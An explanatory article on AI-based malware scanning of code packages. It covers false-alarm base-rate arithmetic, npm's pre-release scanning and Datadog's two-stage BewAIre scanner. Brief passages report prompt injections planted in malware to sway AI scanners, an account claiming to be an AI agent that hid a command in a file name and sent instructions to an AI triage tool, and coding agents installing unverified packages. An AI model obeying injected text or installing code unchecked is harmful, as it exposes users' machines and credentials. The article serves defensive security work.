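# AI agents that scan untrusted code for malware: false alarms and evasion

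## What AI code scanners do and how their errors are counted

An AI code scanner uses a language model to read source code and give a security verdict on it. Companies, security teams and public registries of reusable code run these scanners on code from strangers, mostly to find malicious code, meaning code written to do harm. The simplest scanners ask a model one question. More elaborate ones are agents, in which the model works in a loop and uses tools, for example to open more files or look up who published the code. Scanners of both kinds are often combined with older methods that don't use a language model. Measuring how well they perform involves arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

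### Code from strangers

Programmers rarely write a whole application themselves. They download packages, which are bundles of reusable code, from registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each package can depend on further packages, which the installer also fetches. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, report that npm has 3.57 million packages and 7.09 billion downloads a week, and that an average package implicitly trusts 79 others. Commercial software relies on such packages too. Black Duck (2026) analysed 947 commercial codebases and found that their average number of open-source components had grown by 30% in a year.

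Almost nobody reads all this code. Developers use packages to save time, and they would save little if they checked every line of every dependency. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes millions of developers who install Python packages every day without verifying the name, source or contents. A supply-chain attack exploits this habit by reaching its victims through software they depend on and trust. On March 31, 2026, for example, attackers put code that harvested cloud credentials into litellm, a popular Python package. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of 40,000 affected downloads.

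A malicious npm package can attack users who install it but never use it. It can include an install script, which runs automatically during installation with all of the user's privileges, so inspecting the files afterward is too late to prevent the attack. Guo and colleagues report that only 2.2% of npm packages declare an install script, but 72% of the 6,420 malicious package versions they collected used one.

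Coding agents write software on a user's instructions and can run commands on the user's machine, which removes the person who might have hesitated before installing something. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) gave assistants modified copies of six research-software projects and asked them to install the software in 1,920 trials. Many of the copies carried evidence of origin, such as a cryptographic signature or a signed record of how the software was built, and in some the signature came from the wrong party. The assistants opened such evidence before installing in 9 trials and ran a verification command in none. An approval step before each command did not help. In a smaller supplement, the most capable model, which cost about a dollar a trial, verified nothing.

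Six projects in high-performance and quantum computing are a narrow sample, but there is also evidence from corporate networks. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers found 120 websites whose documentation for AI agents pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages there that reported back when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company ran one within an hour, and a few dozen more machines followed. The records showed that coding agents had started installs. If neither the user nor the agent checks a package, the registry or a tool between the registry and the machine has to check it.

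### Malicious code and vulnerabilities

An AI code scanner can look for vulnerabilities or for malicious code. People often confuse these tasks because in both cases a program reads code and raises alarms. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker could exploit, and the remedy is to repair it. Malicious code works as its author intended, and the remedy is to take it down and warn whoever installed it.

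Vulnerabilities are also much more common than malicious packages. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026) reports a mean of 581 vulnerabilities per codebase in Black Duck's audits, up from 280 a year earlier, so a scanner that looks for them will usually find real ones to report. Malicious packages are rare compared with legitimate ones, and this rarity causes most of the trouble with false alarms.

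Skill at finding vulnerabilities does not guarantee skill at detecting malware, or the reverse. An analyst can in principle demonstrate a vulnerability by making the program misbehave, but has to infer the code's purpose to show that it is malicious. Guo and colleagues call this difficulty a gap between capability and intent. The same JavaScript function can start a build tool or give an outsider control of the machine, and the line of code that calls it does not reveal which. Code can also be vulnerable without being malicious. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports that when coding agents added or updated a package, they picked a version with an already known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, more often than human developers did. A perfect malware scanner would correctly let versions like these through, because they are flawed but not malicious.

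### What each kind of scanner can detect

The simplest malware scanners check code against a list of signatures of known malware, such as a file's digital fingerprint, a web address or a distinctive string of characters. *AgentTrap* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, notes that signature rules depend on such specific patterns, some of which the security community must first report. Install-time guards check whole packages in a similar way. According to *YUL* (2026), products such as Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain wrap the package installer and block anything that a malware database flags. These checks are fast and should seldom raise false alarms, but they miss new malware until somebody reports it.

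Looser rules look for suspicious features instead of known items. They catch new malware but also flag a lot of harmless code. OSSGadget, a Microsoft tool, matches certain keywords even in a package's documentation, and about half of its alarms in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues were false.

Static analysis examines code without running it. Keyword rules are a crude form of it, and better tools follow data through the program. Datadog's GuardDog, for example, checks whether information from a sensitive location on the computer is sent over the network. In the same benchmark, it caught 90% of the malware, 97% of its alarms were correct, and it took under three seconds per package. Static analysis has trouble with code that a program assembles only while it runs, as *CHASE* (2026) notes, and with obfuscation, which is rewriting code so that it still works but is hard to read. A tool that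 checks only JavaScript files would also miss the attack in 21% of the malicious packages, where all the harmful code was in the install scripts.

A sandbox runs suspicious code in an isolated environment and records what it does. This gets around much obfuscation, because disguised code still has to contact its server or read the password file. But the recording covers a limited time on one machine, so it can miss malware that waits or stays inactive in an unfamiliar environment. Ordinary software also often does things that look suspicious. Packj, a tool that traces packages as they run, flagged 95% of the malicious packages in the benchmark and 64% of the harmless ones.

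A language model can read code for its meaning, which rules cannot. *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, a paper on PyPI by Guo, Liu and colleagues, puts the false-positive rate of existing tools at 15–30% and attributes it to simple rules that treat legitimate and malicious uses of the same function alike. A model that is given a file in a single call and asked whether it is malicious can recognise that a package for formatting dates has no reason to read saved passwords.

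An AI scanner has much more trouble with evidence that lies outside the text it receives. Ryan and colleagues asked 13 models to identify the specific signs of malice in 370 malicious Python packages. The models missed 29% of the cases in which the code ran operating-system commands, which are visible in the code itself, and 75% of the cases in which a package's name imitated a popular package's name. Ryan and colleagues attribute the higher figure to missing information, since a scanner needs download statistics to recognise an imitation reliably. They say it also needs an author's history to recognise a suspicious author.

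A comparison by Guo and colleagues shows how much the surrounding evidence matters. They ran two detectors on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which they rebuilt from its published description, has the model challenge its own conclusions over three rounds, and it caught 44% of the malware. IntelGuard, which gives the model known malicious examples to compare the code against, caught 94%.

An agent can gather information that a single model call lacks. It can open the other files in the package, compare a new version with the last one or look up the author, and then decide what to examine next. *CHASE* uses language-model agents to analyze PyPI packages, in response to a complaint that earlier detectors do not reveal the complete chain of an attack or its final aim. This kind of investigation is slow. Even SocketAI's three fixed rounds took 146 seconds per package, or 24 packages an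 hour, compared with 1,412 for GuardDog. That is one reason to run a fast first pass before an investigating agent, as Datadog does.

Every scanner that relies on a language model also has a weakness that signatures lack, because the attacker writes what the model reads. Prompt injection is text placed in that material to act as an instruction to the model. Ars Technica's *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools* (2026) attributes the problem to an inherent limit of language models, which cannot distinguish a user's legitimate instructions from malicious ones in emails, source code or other outside content. A pattern-matching rule only compares characters, so it cannot follow instructions in the text. Real malware already contains prompt injections aimed at AI scanners. The unregistered package names in Schneier's report are a different problem, since the documentation there was written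 in good faith. A scan can also end without a verdict because of a safety refusal, in which the model or its safety filter declines to answer because the content looks dangerous.

### False alarms and the base rate

A scanner can err in two ways. A false positive, or false alarm, is harmless code that it flags, and a false negative, or miss, is harmful code that it passes. Recall is the share of harmful items that the scanner catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Whoever does the triage, the sorting of alarms into real and false, cares more about precision, the share of flagged items that are really harmful. Precision depends on recall and the false-positive rate, and also on the base rate, which is the share of all scanned items that are harmful:

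precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 packages are malicious, a base rate of 0.1%. A scanner with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 95 of the malicious packages and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so its precision would be only about 9%.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
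|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | about 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 10 | about 90% |

Raising recall hardly improves precision. A scanner that caught all 100 malicious packages at a false-positive rate of 1% would still have a precision of about 9%.

The argument comes from intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins in a computer system's activity records. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) starts with the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick people who test positive. People who guess at this chance tend to ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate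 fallacy.

Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million activity records a day, about 20 of which come from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother with them. False alarms therefore waste staff time, and staff who learn that alarms are usually false will also ignore the true ones.

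The problem remains. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that false-positive rates had fallen about tenfold in the nearly twenty years after Axelsson's paper, but the volume of data had grown by much more. The review also cites a pace of 12 alerts an hour for a human analyst. At that pace, the 1,094 alarms in the first row of the table would take one analyst about 91 hours to review, and a package probably takes longer to judge than a network alert.

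Published precision figures depend on the share of malicious packages in the test set. IntelGuard reached a precision of 98% in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, where nearly half of the packages were malicious. It raised 108 false alarms on 7,288 harmless packages, a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the formula gives the same scanner a precision of about 6%. That is probably too low for a whole registry, because the benchmark's harmless packages were heavily downloaded ones, which trigger more false alarms than a random sample would.

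Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can mislead even more. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a trial at a company whose detector examined 1,596 package releases over 37 days with 97.12% accuracy. No attacks on those packages occurred during the trial, so all 46 alarms were false, and a scanner that never flagged anything would have scored 100%.

The trial's 46 false alarms came to 1.24 a day, which a security engineer can review in minutes, so the company could accept a setting with an expected false-positive rate of 10% in exchange for higher recall. For PyPI as a whole, the same detector ran at 0.1% and produced 2.48 true and 2.18 false alarms a day, a precision of about 53%. The tolerable error rate depends on how much code is scanned. PyPI's administrators, interviewed for *Bad Snakes*, a 2023 study of malware scanning on PyPI, considered even 0.01% unacceptably high.

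Nobody knows the true base rate. Ryan and colleagues estimate 73 harmless packages on PyPI for every malicious one, but they compare all malicious packages on record with the registry's total stock. A registry that scans new uploads needs to know what share of those uploads is malicious. *MalGuard* (2025) tested a detector on 64,348 packages collected from PyPI's uploads over about five weeks. The detector flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. The reviewers checked only the flagged packages, so the base rate in this sample was at least 0.18%.

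The rate also changes over time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* (2026) cites the security company Sonatype's count of 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, or about 1,250 a day. For the first quarter of 2026, Sonatype (2026) reported the equivalent of one every six minutes, or 240 a day. If the two counts are comparable, a scanner with unchanged recall and an unchanged false-positive rate would have had lower precision in early 2026 than in 2025.

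### When the attacker can test first

Attackers change their malware in response to scanners, so an error rate measured on one set of code may not hold for new code. The false-positive rate is steadier than recall, since honest developers do not write their code to evade scanners. In the study by Guo and colleagues, one classifier trained on earlier malware caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. The newer malicious code was simpler and looked more like ordinary software.

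Attackers can also test their malware against scanners before they release it. Criminals have long paid for services that scan a malicious file with many antivirus products and report which ones flag it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes one such service, and CyberScoop (2025) reported that an international police operation had seized another, AVCheck, in May 2025. An attacker may not need a service to test against package scanners, because several of the tools in these studies are free to download and anyone can buy access to the commercial models behind others.

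A malicious package has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a scanner with 95% recall. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 14 of them would have a better than even chance of getting at least one package through. Private testing lets the attacker make these attempts without penalty and without the defender seeing them, and an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than this estimate.

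Benchmarks capture little of this. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 80% of the malicious packages used no evasion technique, which they attribute to npm not scanning packages before publication in the years they studied. Recall on that collection therefore mostly measures how well a scanner catches attackers who had no reason to hide.

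## npm: scanning every new package before release

GitHub, the code-hosting company that owns npm, scanned the registry for malware well before it let the scanner hold back any packages. In *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub*, published on April 1, 2026, GitHub principal engineer Zachary Steindler wrote that developers published more than 30,000 packages a day on npm, hundreds of which contained malicious code. GitHub scanned every version, and a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted on it. At that scale, Steindler wrote, "even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate publishes daily".

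Previously, people could install a malicious package before anyone had dealt with it. On July 28, npm announced that it would scan packages before they became available. A correct detection can now protect every user, but a false alarm can stop an honest author's release. npm has not said whether the scanner uses a language model, but the false alarm calculations are the same either way.

### What a 1% false-positive rate would mean

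GitHub has not published the scanner's recall or false-positive rate, so this example uses illustrative figures. It assumes 30,000 harmless releases and 300 malicious ones a day, which fits Steindler's description. A scanner with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 285 of the malicious releases and miss 15. It would also flag 300 harmless releases, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be false.

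Somebody would then have to review 585 alarms a day. At 12 an hour, the pace for network alerts, that is about 49 hours of work, or six people on eight-hour shifts every day of the year. If each package took 20 minutes to judge, the work would take 195 hours and 24 people. GitHub could probably afford either. The bigger problem would be that developers of the 300 harmless releases would have to wait for a reviewer each time.

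The share of alarms that are false also depends on how much malware there is, and outside counts differ widely from GitHub's "hundreds". OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, a critique from a site that tracks malicious packages, cites around 46 malicious npm packages a day earlier in 2026. Sonatype's first-quarter count of about 240 a day is closer to GitHub's but is not limited to npm. With 46 malicious releases a day instead of 300, the same scanner would raise just as many false alarms and far fewer true ones.

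| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision with 300 malicious releases a day | Precision with 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | about 49% | about 13% |
| 0.1% | 30 | about 90% | about 59% |
| 0.01% | 3 | about 99% | about 94% |

Some of the gap between the counts may come from whether packages or versions were counted. When the ChainDrop worm spread through npm in August 2026, *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reported 444 packages but 2,212 malicious versions of them. Two days later, a Singapore government advisory, *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (CSA Singapore, 2026), put the number of versions at over 1,300. If counts of one attack differ this much, daily totals for a whole registry will differ too.

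Outside counts also partly depend on GitHub's. Many companies share their findings through a public list of malicious packages kept by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* reports that more than half of the new npm entries each month came from GitHub. The list also has a folder for reports that turned out to be wrong, so a count can include packages that the list's maintainers later clear.

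### What registries will tolerate

PyPI faced the same problem earlier, at a smaller scale. In *Bad Snakes*, its administrators rejected a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which would mean three false alarms a day at npm's illustrative volume. None of the three tools tested in the study, which included PyPI's own malware checks, came near that rate. Their false-positive rates ranged from 15% to 97%. Stricter thresholds lowered the rates, but the tools then caught too little malware to be useful.

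PyPI had come to rely instead on outside security researchers, who scanned the registry with their own tools, threw out the false alarms and reported the rest to the administrators. This kept the administrators' workload small, but it only works after release, because outsiders can't scan a package they can't yet download. A registry that wants to stop malware before release has to deal with the false alarms itself or give somebody early access.

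npm once had few enough cases for this. In an archived post on its blog, npm introduced the one person who worked through its security inbox every day. The team handled 25 qualified incidents in an average week, and at least one of them was malware.

npm once removed a legitimate author and all of the author's packages, some of them heavily used, after its anti-spam system mistakenly linked the author to a spammer (InfoQ, 2018). The spammer had published a package containing the README, or description file, from one of the author's packages, and the system matched the two files. Staff soon restored everything, but the packages' absence had exposed a serious weakness that an attacker could have used to get malicious code into other people's projects.

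In July 2025, npm mistook Stylus, a widely used tool for styling web pages, for malware. Developers who depended on the package could not build their software during the outage, which Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* puts at about 12 hours. The maintainer had to ask for help on social media.

False alarms on Stylus and on an abandoned hobby project count equally in a false-positive rate, so the rate is a poor guide to harm. Harm also depends on when the mistake occurs. If npm wrongly blocks a new version before release, the older versions normally stay available and other people's builds keep working. Most false alarms before release are therefore less harmful than the Stylus outage, except when the blocked version contains an urgent security fix.

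### A flood of packages without malware

Volume can overwhelm review even if every alarm is justified. In autumn 2025, security researchers at Amazon identified more than 150,000 npm packages that existed only to earn cryptocurrency from tea.xyz, which rewards open-source developers according to measures of how much their packages matter. The people behind the campaign automatically generated packages that had no real function but depended on one another, which inflated those measures. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* notes that a similar campaign in April 2024 involved about 15,000 packages.

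Based on the figures in Steindler's post, 150,000 packages is about five days of npm's normal intake. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need 12,500 hours, or roughly six working years. Amazon's team finished in under three weeks because it investigated the packages as one campaign. It introduced a new detection rule, combined with AI, on October 24. By November 7 the system had flagged thousands of packages, and the team began looking for shared features, such as cloned code and predictable names. It reported the packages to OpenSSF in bulk until November 12, and each received an identifier within 30 minutes on average.

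According to AWS, the packages had no overtly malicious code. A malware scanner that read only one of them could pass it and arguably be right, since the abuse was visible only across many packages. The base rate of malware also depends heavily on whether packages like these count. If Sonatype included them in its 2025 total of 454,648, they made up about a third of it.

### Publish, hold or block

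npm set out the new procedure on July 28 in GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*. Once a developer submits a package, npm scans it before anyone can install it. It then publishes the package as normal, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The delay is typically about five minutes, though it can reach 15 minutes or more at busy times or for certain packages. npm does not guarantee these times.

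The publisher of a blocked package "may" receive a notification with an option to appeal. npm gives no deadline for answering appeals. npm may also act against the publisher's account, depending on how severe the finding is and how confident npm is in it, so a serious false alarm could lead to action against an honest developer's account as well as a blocked release.

The rest of the announcement concerns legitimate code that resembles malware, which npm calls dual-use content. The examples in npm's policy (npm, 2026) are security research utilities, tools that obfuscate code, and penetration-testing tools, which security staff use to attack their own systems and find weaknesses. GitHub has long allowed such material on its main site and presumes good intentions. npm also presumes good intentions but requires publishers to declare the content, because people rarely look at npm packages before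 installing them.

An author makes the declaration in two places, a machine-readable field in the package's metadata and a text file named DISCLOSURE. The file explains in the author's own words what the risky functions do and what legitimate use they have. npm's Trust & Safety team may consult it when reviewing the package. A declaration can lead to additional scanning suited to such tools, but it doesn't guarantee publication, and npm still forbids malware whatever its author declares.

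Authors who declare must also have someone approve each release with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. This makes it harder for a thief with stolen credentials to take over a package whose suspicious features npm has already accepted. The announcement lists trusted publishing, in which an automated build service releases the package without a stored password, as an acceptable method, but the policy allows it only if a person then approves the release.

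### OpenSourceMalware's objections

OpenSourceMalware welcomed scanning before release, because a malicious package can't do harm if nobody can install it, but criticized npm for disclosing so little about the scan. In its announcement, npm named no scanning engine or partner and gave no start date, detection method, catch rate, false-positive rate or time limit for appeals. A GitHub post from the same day, on measures such as waiting periods and limits on install scripts, does not mention the new scan.

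These omissions are easy to confirm. OpenSourceMalware also draws conclusions about how the system works, none of which npm has confirmed. For example, it states that the engine and rules are the ones GitHub was already running in April. This is plausible, since Steindler wrote that GitHub was constantly updating its detections and didn't mention a replacement, but much could have changed in four months.

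The critique mainly argues that npm must have automated the decision to block packages. In April a person confirmed every detection, but in July npm described a typical delay of about five minutes, and OpenSourceMalware does not believe that people can review hundreds of detections a day that quickly. Steindler's 1% remark had seemed to warn against automating this decision.

The five-minute figure alone does not prove this, because it is the delay for a typical release. In the illustrative calculation, the scanner flags only about 2% of releases, so the typical delay would still be five minutes even if every flagged package waited a day for a reviewer. npm lists a hold for manual review as one of the possible outcomes.

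Other parts of npm's documents offer better evidence of automated blocking. npm lists blocking as a separate outcome from holding, which would be odd if a person had to look at every package before npm blocked it. It also warns authors of undeclared dual-use packages that it may block them "by default", and according to its policy, declarations let it tell security tools from malware without manually reviewing every release. Most likely, npm blocks packages automatically when the scanner's confidence is high and sends doubtful cases to people. If so, the false-positive rate among high-confidence verdicts matters most, and it should be lower than the overall rate.

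In another service, GitHub already publishes warnings about malicious packages without a person reading each one, because a review queue of several days would help the attacker. To limit the damage from errors, GitHub stops any import of new warnings that exceeds a set size and alerts staff, who can undo a bad batch in one step. But a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistakenly blocked release, so this does not establish whether npm blocks releases without human review.

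Five minutes is enough time for an AI scanner or a short sandbox run, so the time limit doesn't support OpenSourceMalware's other inference, that npm must be using fast static analysis and signatures because it has no time for lengthy sandbox work. SocketAI's three rounds with a language model took 146 seconds per package in tests by Guo and colleagues, about half of npm's typical delay, and npm can scan many packages in parallel. Long observation or a lengthy investigation by an agent would not fit unless npm held the package.

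The dual-use rule can reduce false alarms even if attackers never file a DISCLOSURE, because its purpose is to separate honest developers of suspicious-looking code from everybody else. If half of the 300 daily false alarms in the example came from security tools, the developers declared all of those tools, and npm handled them separately, the precision of the remaining alarms would rise from about 49% to about 66%. Attackers probably won't comply, which supports the objection that all the paperwork falls on researchers and makers of defensive tools.

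The benefit depends on maintainers knowing that the rule applies to them. npm says it is emailing maintainers who need to declare, which implies that it has a list, but OpenSourceMalware objects that nobody can check whether they are on it. The policy also doesn't mention bug bounty researchers, who publish test packages under names that a company may use internally, to see whether the company's systems download them by mistake. OpenSourceMalware says this happens every day and that it can't tell whether such packages count as dual-use.

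The policy allows an author to withdraw a declaration after a review by the Trust & Safety team. OpenSourceMalware wrongly describes the declaration as permanent, even for an author who later removes the risky function, though the announcement does read that way.

### After the announcement

ChainDrop began to spread on August 4, a week after the announcement. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million downloads a week. They added code that stole credentials and used them to infect more packages. The first infected releases went through the project's normal build process and carried valid signed records of their origin, so a scanner that trusted such records would have counted them as evidence that the releases were safe.

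Likhith's 2,212 malicious versions appeared in under four hours, or more than nine a minute. Elastic Security Labs (2026) learned of the ChainDrop attack from its own monitoring tool. The attack can't count as a test of npm's new scan, because npm had given no start date and none of these reports establishes whether the scan checked the infected versions. If the scan was already running, it failed badly within days of being announced.

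A smaller case in September is stronger evidence that the scan missed malware. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido found a worm in four new npm releases that had got past npm's malware scanning. Researchers had already documented this worm's code. OpenSourceMalware, though it had doubts about the new scan, had expected it to catch exact copies of known patterns from the same family of worms. Either the attackers had changed the code enough to avoid a match, or the scan was weaker than OpenSourceMalware assumed.

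Scanning packages at release does nothing about malware already in the registry, unless npm also rescans old packages. In October, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) described eight malicious packages from a campaign that had begun in August 2023. GitHub has meanwhile added other defences. Later that month, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (Zorz, 2026) covered one of them, a firewall that lets companies refuse brand-new versions.

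These cases can't show the scanner's recall, because outsiders can find the malware that npm let through but never see the packages it stopped. The public record will therefore look bad even if the scanner works well. False alarms become public only if an author complains. npm does not appear to have published any figures on blocked packages, appeals or error rates since the launch.

Chainguard, which supplies vetted open-source software, was more open about problems with a similar check. On August 11, Chainguard (2026) reported on its status page that its malware scanning had wrongly blocked a small number of packages. A backlog of scans had also built up, and requests for harmless packages in the queue could fail until their scans were done.

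## Datadog: a cheap first pass and an investigating agent

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring and securing computer systems, has published far more about its scanner than npm has. Datadog built the scanner, BewAIre, to check pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that other people can review before accepting. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week across its public and internal projects.

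Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe the first version, from 2025, in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. It gave a language model the diff (the changed lines) and some information about the author and the project, and asked whether the change was malicious. It split long diffs into chunks and flagged the whole change if the model flagged any chunk. Early prototypes flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. Over six months, the team brought this false-positive rate below 0.03%, mainly by describing known false alarms in the model's instructions, excluding safe patterns and collecting more examples. At Datadog's volume, 0.03% would mean about three false alarms a week, which a security team can easily check.

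Lamb and colleagues also report accuracy above 99.3% and balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless changes that the scanner passes. If BewAIre passed nearly all harmless changes, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% would mean a recall of only about 87%, despite the high plain accuracy.

### From one model call to two stages

More capable models made fewer mistakes but cost more, and the largest diffs did not fit into a single model call. *From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues) describes the two-stage design Datadog adopted in response.

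An inexpensive model, the filter, reads every diff and labels it suspicious or benign. The scan ends there for benign diffs, while suspicious ones go to an agent that runs on a stronger model. The agent can open other files, list earlier commits (saved changes), look up the author's account history and affiliation, and check any new dependencies. It can also find code that the author added and then removed, which would not appear in the final diff.

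This context matters because a diff often fits both an innocent and a malicious explanation. A change that gives a program wider permissions could be routine maintenance or preparation for a theft. The agent has reason to clear the change if its author has maintained those settings for years and it matches their earlier work, but to confirm the alarm if the author's account is a few days old and the change adds a dependency whose name imitates a popular package.

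Context can also mislead the agent if an attacker has taken over a trusted account, because the author's good record is then weak evidence that a change is safe. In the 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a component of many automated build systems, the attacker used a bot's stolen credentials and made the change look like the work of a common update tool.

### The hackerbot-claw pull requests

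On February 27, 2026, an account named hackerbot-claw opened a pull request in one of Datadog's public projects. The account claimed to be an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the account targeted nine repositories at six organizations within four days. The pull request hid a command in a file name that was meant to make Datadog's build system download and run the attacker's code.

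The filter recognized the hidden command from the diff alone. The agent then found that the account was seven days old, with no profile information and no followers, and that nobody had reviewed the change. Many honest newcomers have accounts like that, so these facts would be weak evidence against someone correcting a spelling mistake, but together with a hidden command they made an innocent explanation very unlikely. This was not a hard test of the agent, because the diff was already strong evidence of an attack.

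BewAIre flagged the first pull request 33 seconds after it opened, but the build system had already run the command at 17 seconds. That attempt failed, but a second pull request 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker used it to add a harmless commit on a separate branch of the project. BewAIre flagged both pull requests but stopped neither, because the build system did not wait for its result. Datadog's access rules limited the damage by keeping the attacker away from the main code, and the build step had no critical secrets to steal.

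The same account also filed two issues, or problem reports, in another Datadog project. The issues contained instructions aimed at a different AI tool, which assigns incoming issues to teams. The tool did not follow them.

### What zero false alarms can prove

Datadog tested the two-stage design on 690 diffs. Doutre and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.86% and that false positives fell from 17 to 0. Total errors therefore fell from 18 to one, and the remaining error must have been a malicious change that BewAIre passed. Datadog has not published how many of the 690 diffs were malicious, so the recall is unknown; it would be 95% if 20 were malicious and 99.5% if 200 were.

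A scanner that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for such cases. If a scanner raises no false alarms on n harmless changes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is about 3/n. This is because, with a true rate of p, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n.

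With n = 690, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 0.43%. The real limit is somewhat higher, because n should include only harmless changes. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.43%, which would produce about 130 false alarms a day among npm's 30,000 daily releases, or about 43 a week among Datadog's own pull requests. Ruling out a rate above the 0.01% that PyPI's administrators rejected would take about 30,000 harmless changes with no false alarms.

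This calculation also assumes that the test changes resemble the ones BewAIre will scan later. The team deliberately included harmless changes that look risky, which should make the test harder than normal use. But it also regularly added new false alarms to its data and used known ones to adjust the model's instructions, so BewAIre may do better on familiar examples than on new code.

The difficult examples may explain why Datadog's false-alarm rates appear to conflict. Seventeen false alarms in 690 diffs is a rate of at least 2.5%, about 80 times the 0.03% reported for the first version. A test on a few hundred changes could not have measured a rate as low as 0.03%, since a single false alarm would exceed 0.1%. The 0.03% probably comes from the months when BewAIre ran on live pull requests and security staff judged every alarm.

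### The arithmetic of two stages

BewAIre reports an attack only if both the filter and the agent flag it, so overall recall can't be higher than the filter's recall. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about medicine, where a patient whom the first test misses never gets the second test, however good it is.

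Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, gives the formulas for two tests in sequence. If their errors are independent, their recalls multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. Two stages with 95% recall each would catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of attacks. If the filter flagged 5% of harmless changes and the agent, run on all of them, would flag 1%, both would flag only 0.05%. Adding the agent would lower recall by about five percentage points and remove 99% of the filter's false alarms.

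Independence is a strong assumption, because code that confuses one model may well confuse another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models used as judges. Together, the ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

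If the errors of two stages have correlation ρ, and their false-positive rates are F₁ and F₂, the overall false-positive rate is

F₁F₂ + ρ√(F₁(1 − F₁)F₂(1 − F₂))

The same formula works for recall. The table applies it to the example above, first with independent errors, then with a correlation of 0.21, and finally with as much overlap as the two error rates allow.

| Errors of the two stages | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms per 30,000 harmless changes |
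|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 90% | 0.05% | 15 |
| Correlation of 0.21 | about 91% | about 0.5% | about 150 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 95% | 1% | 300 |

A modest correlation between the two stages hardly changes recall but produces ten times as many false alarms. Multiplying the stages' false-positive rates could therefore greatly underestimate the scanner's overall rate.

Nobody has published this correlation for BewAIre, and the studies of AI judges did not involve malware. Of those studies, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is the closest to Datadog's design, because it tested passing cases from one kind of automated judge to another. It found only small gains, since both kinds made errors in the same places. But BewAIre's agent has information that the filter lacks, which should make their errors less alike than those of two models reading the same text.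 The fall from 17 false alarms to none supports this. Even so, if the agent reviewed and cleared all 17, it could still be wrong about up to 16% of the filter's false alarms, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

Datadog tuned the filter to be "extra wary", accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, because nothing later in the pipeline can correct a miss. A false alarm leads to one run of the agent, which will usually correct it.

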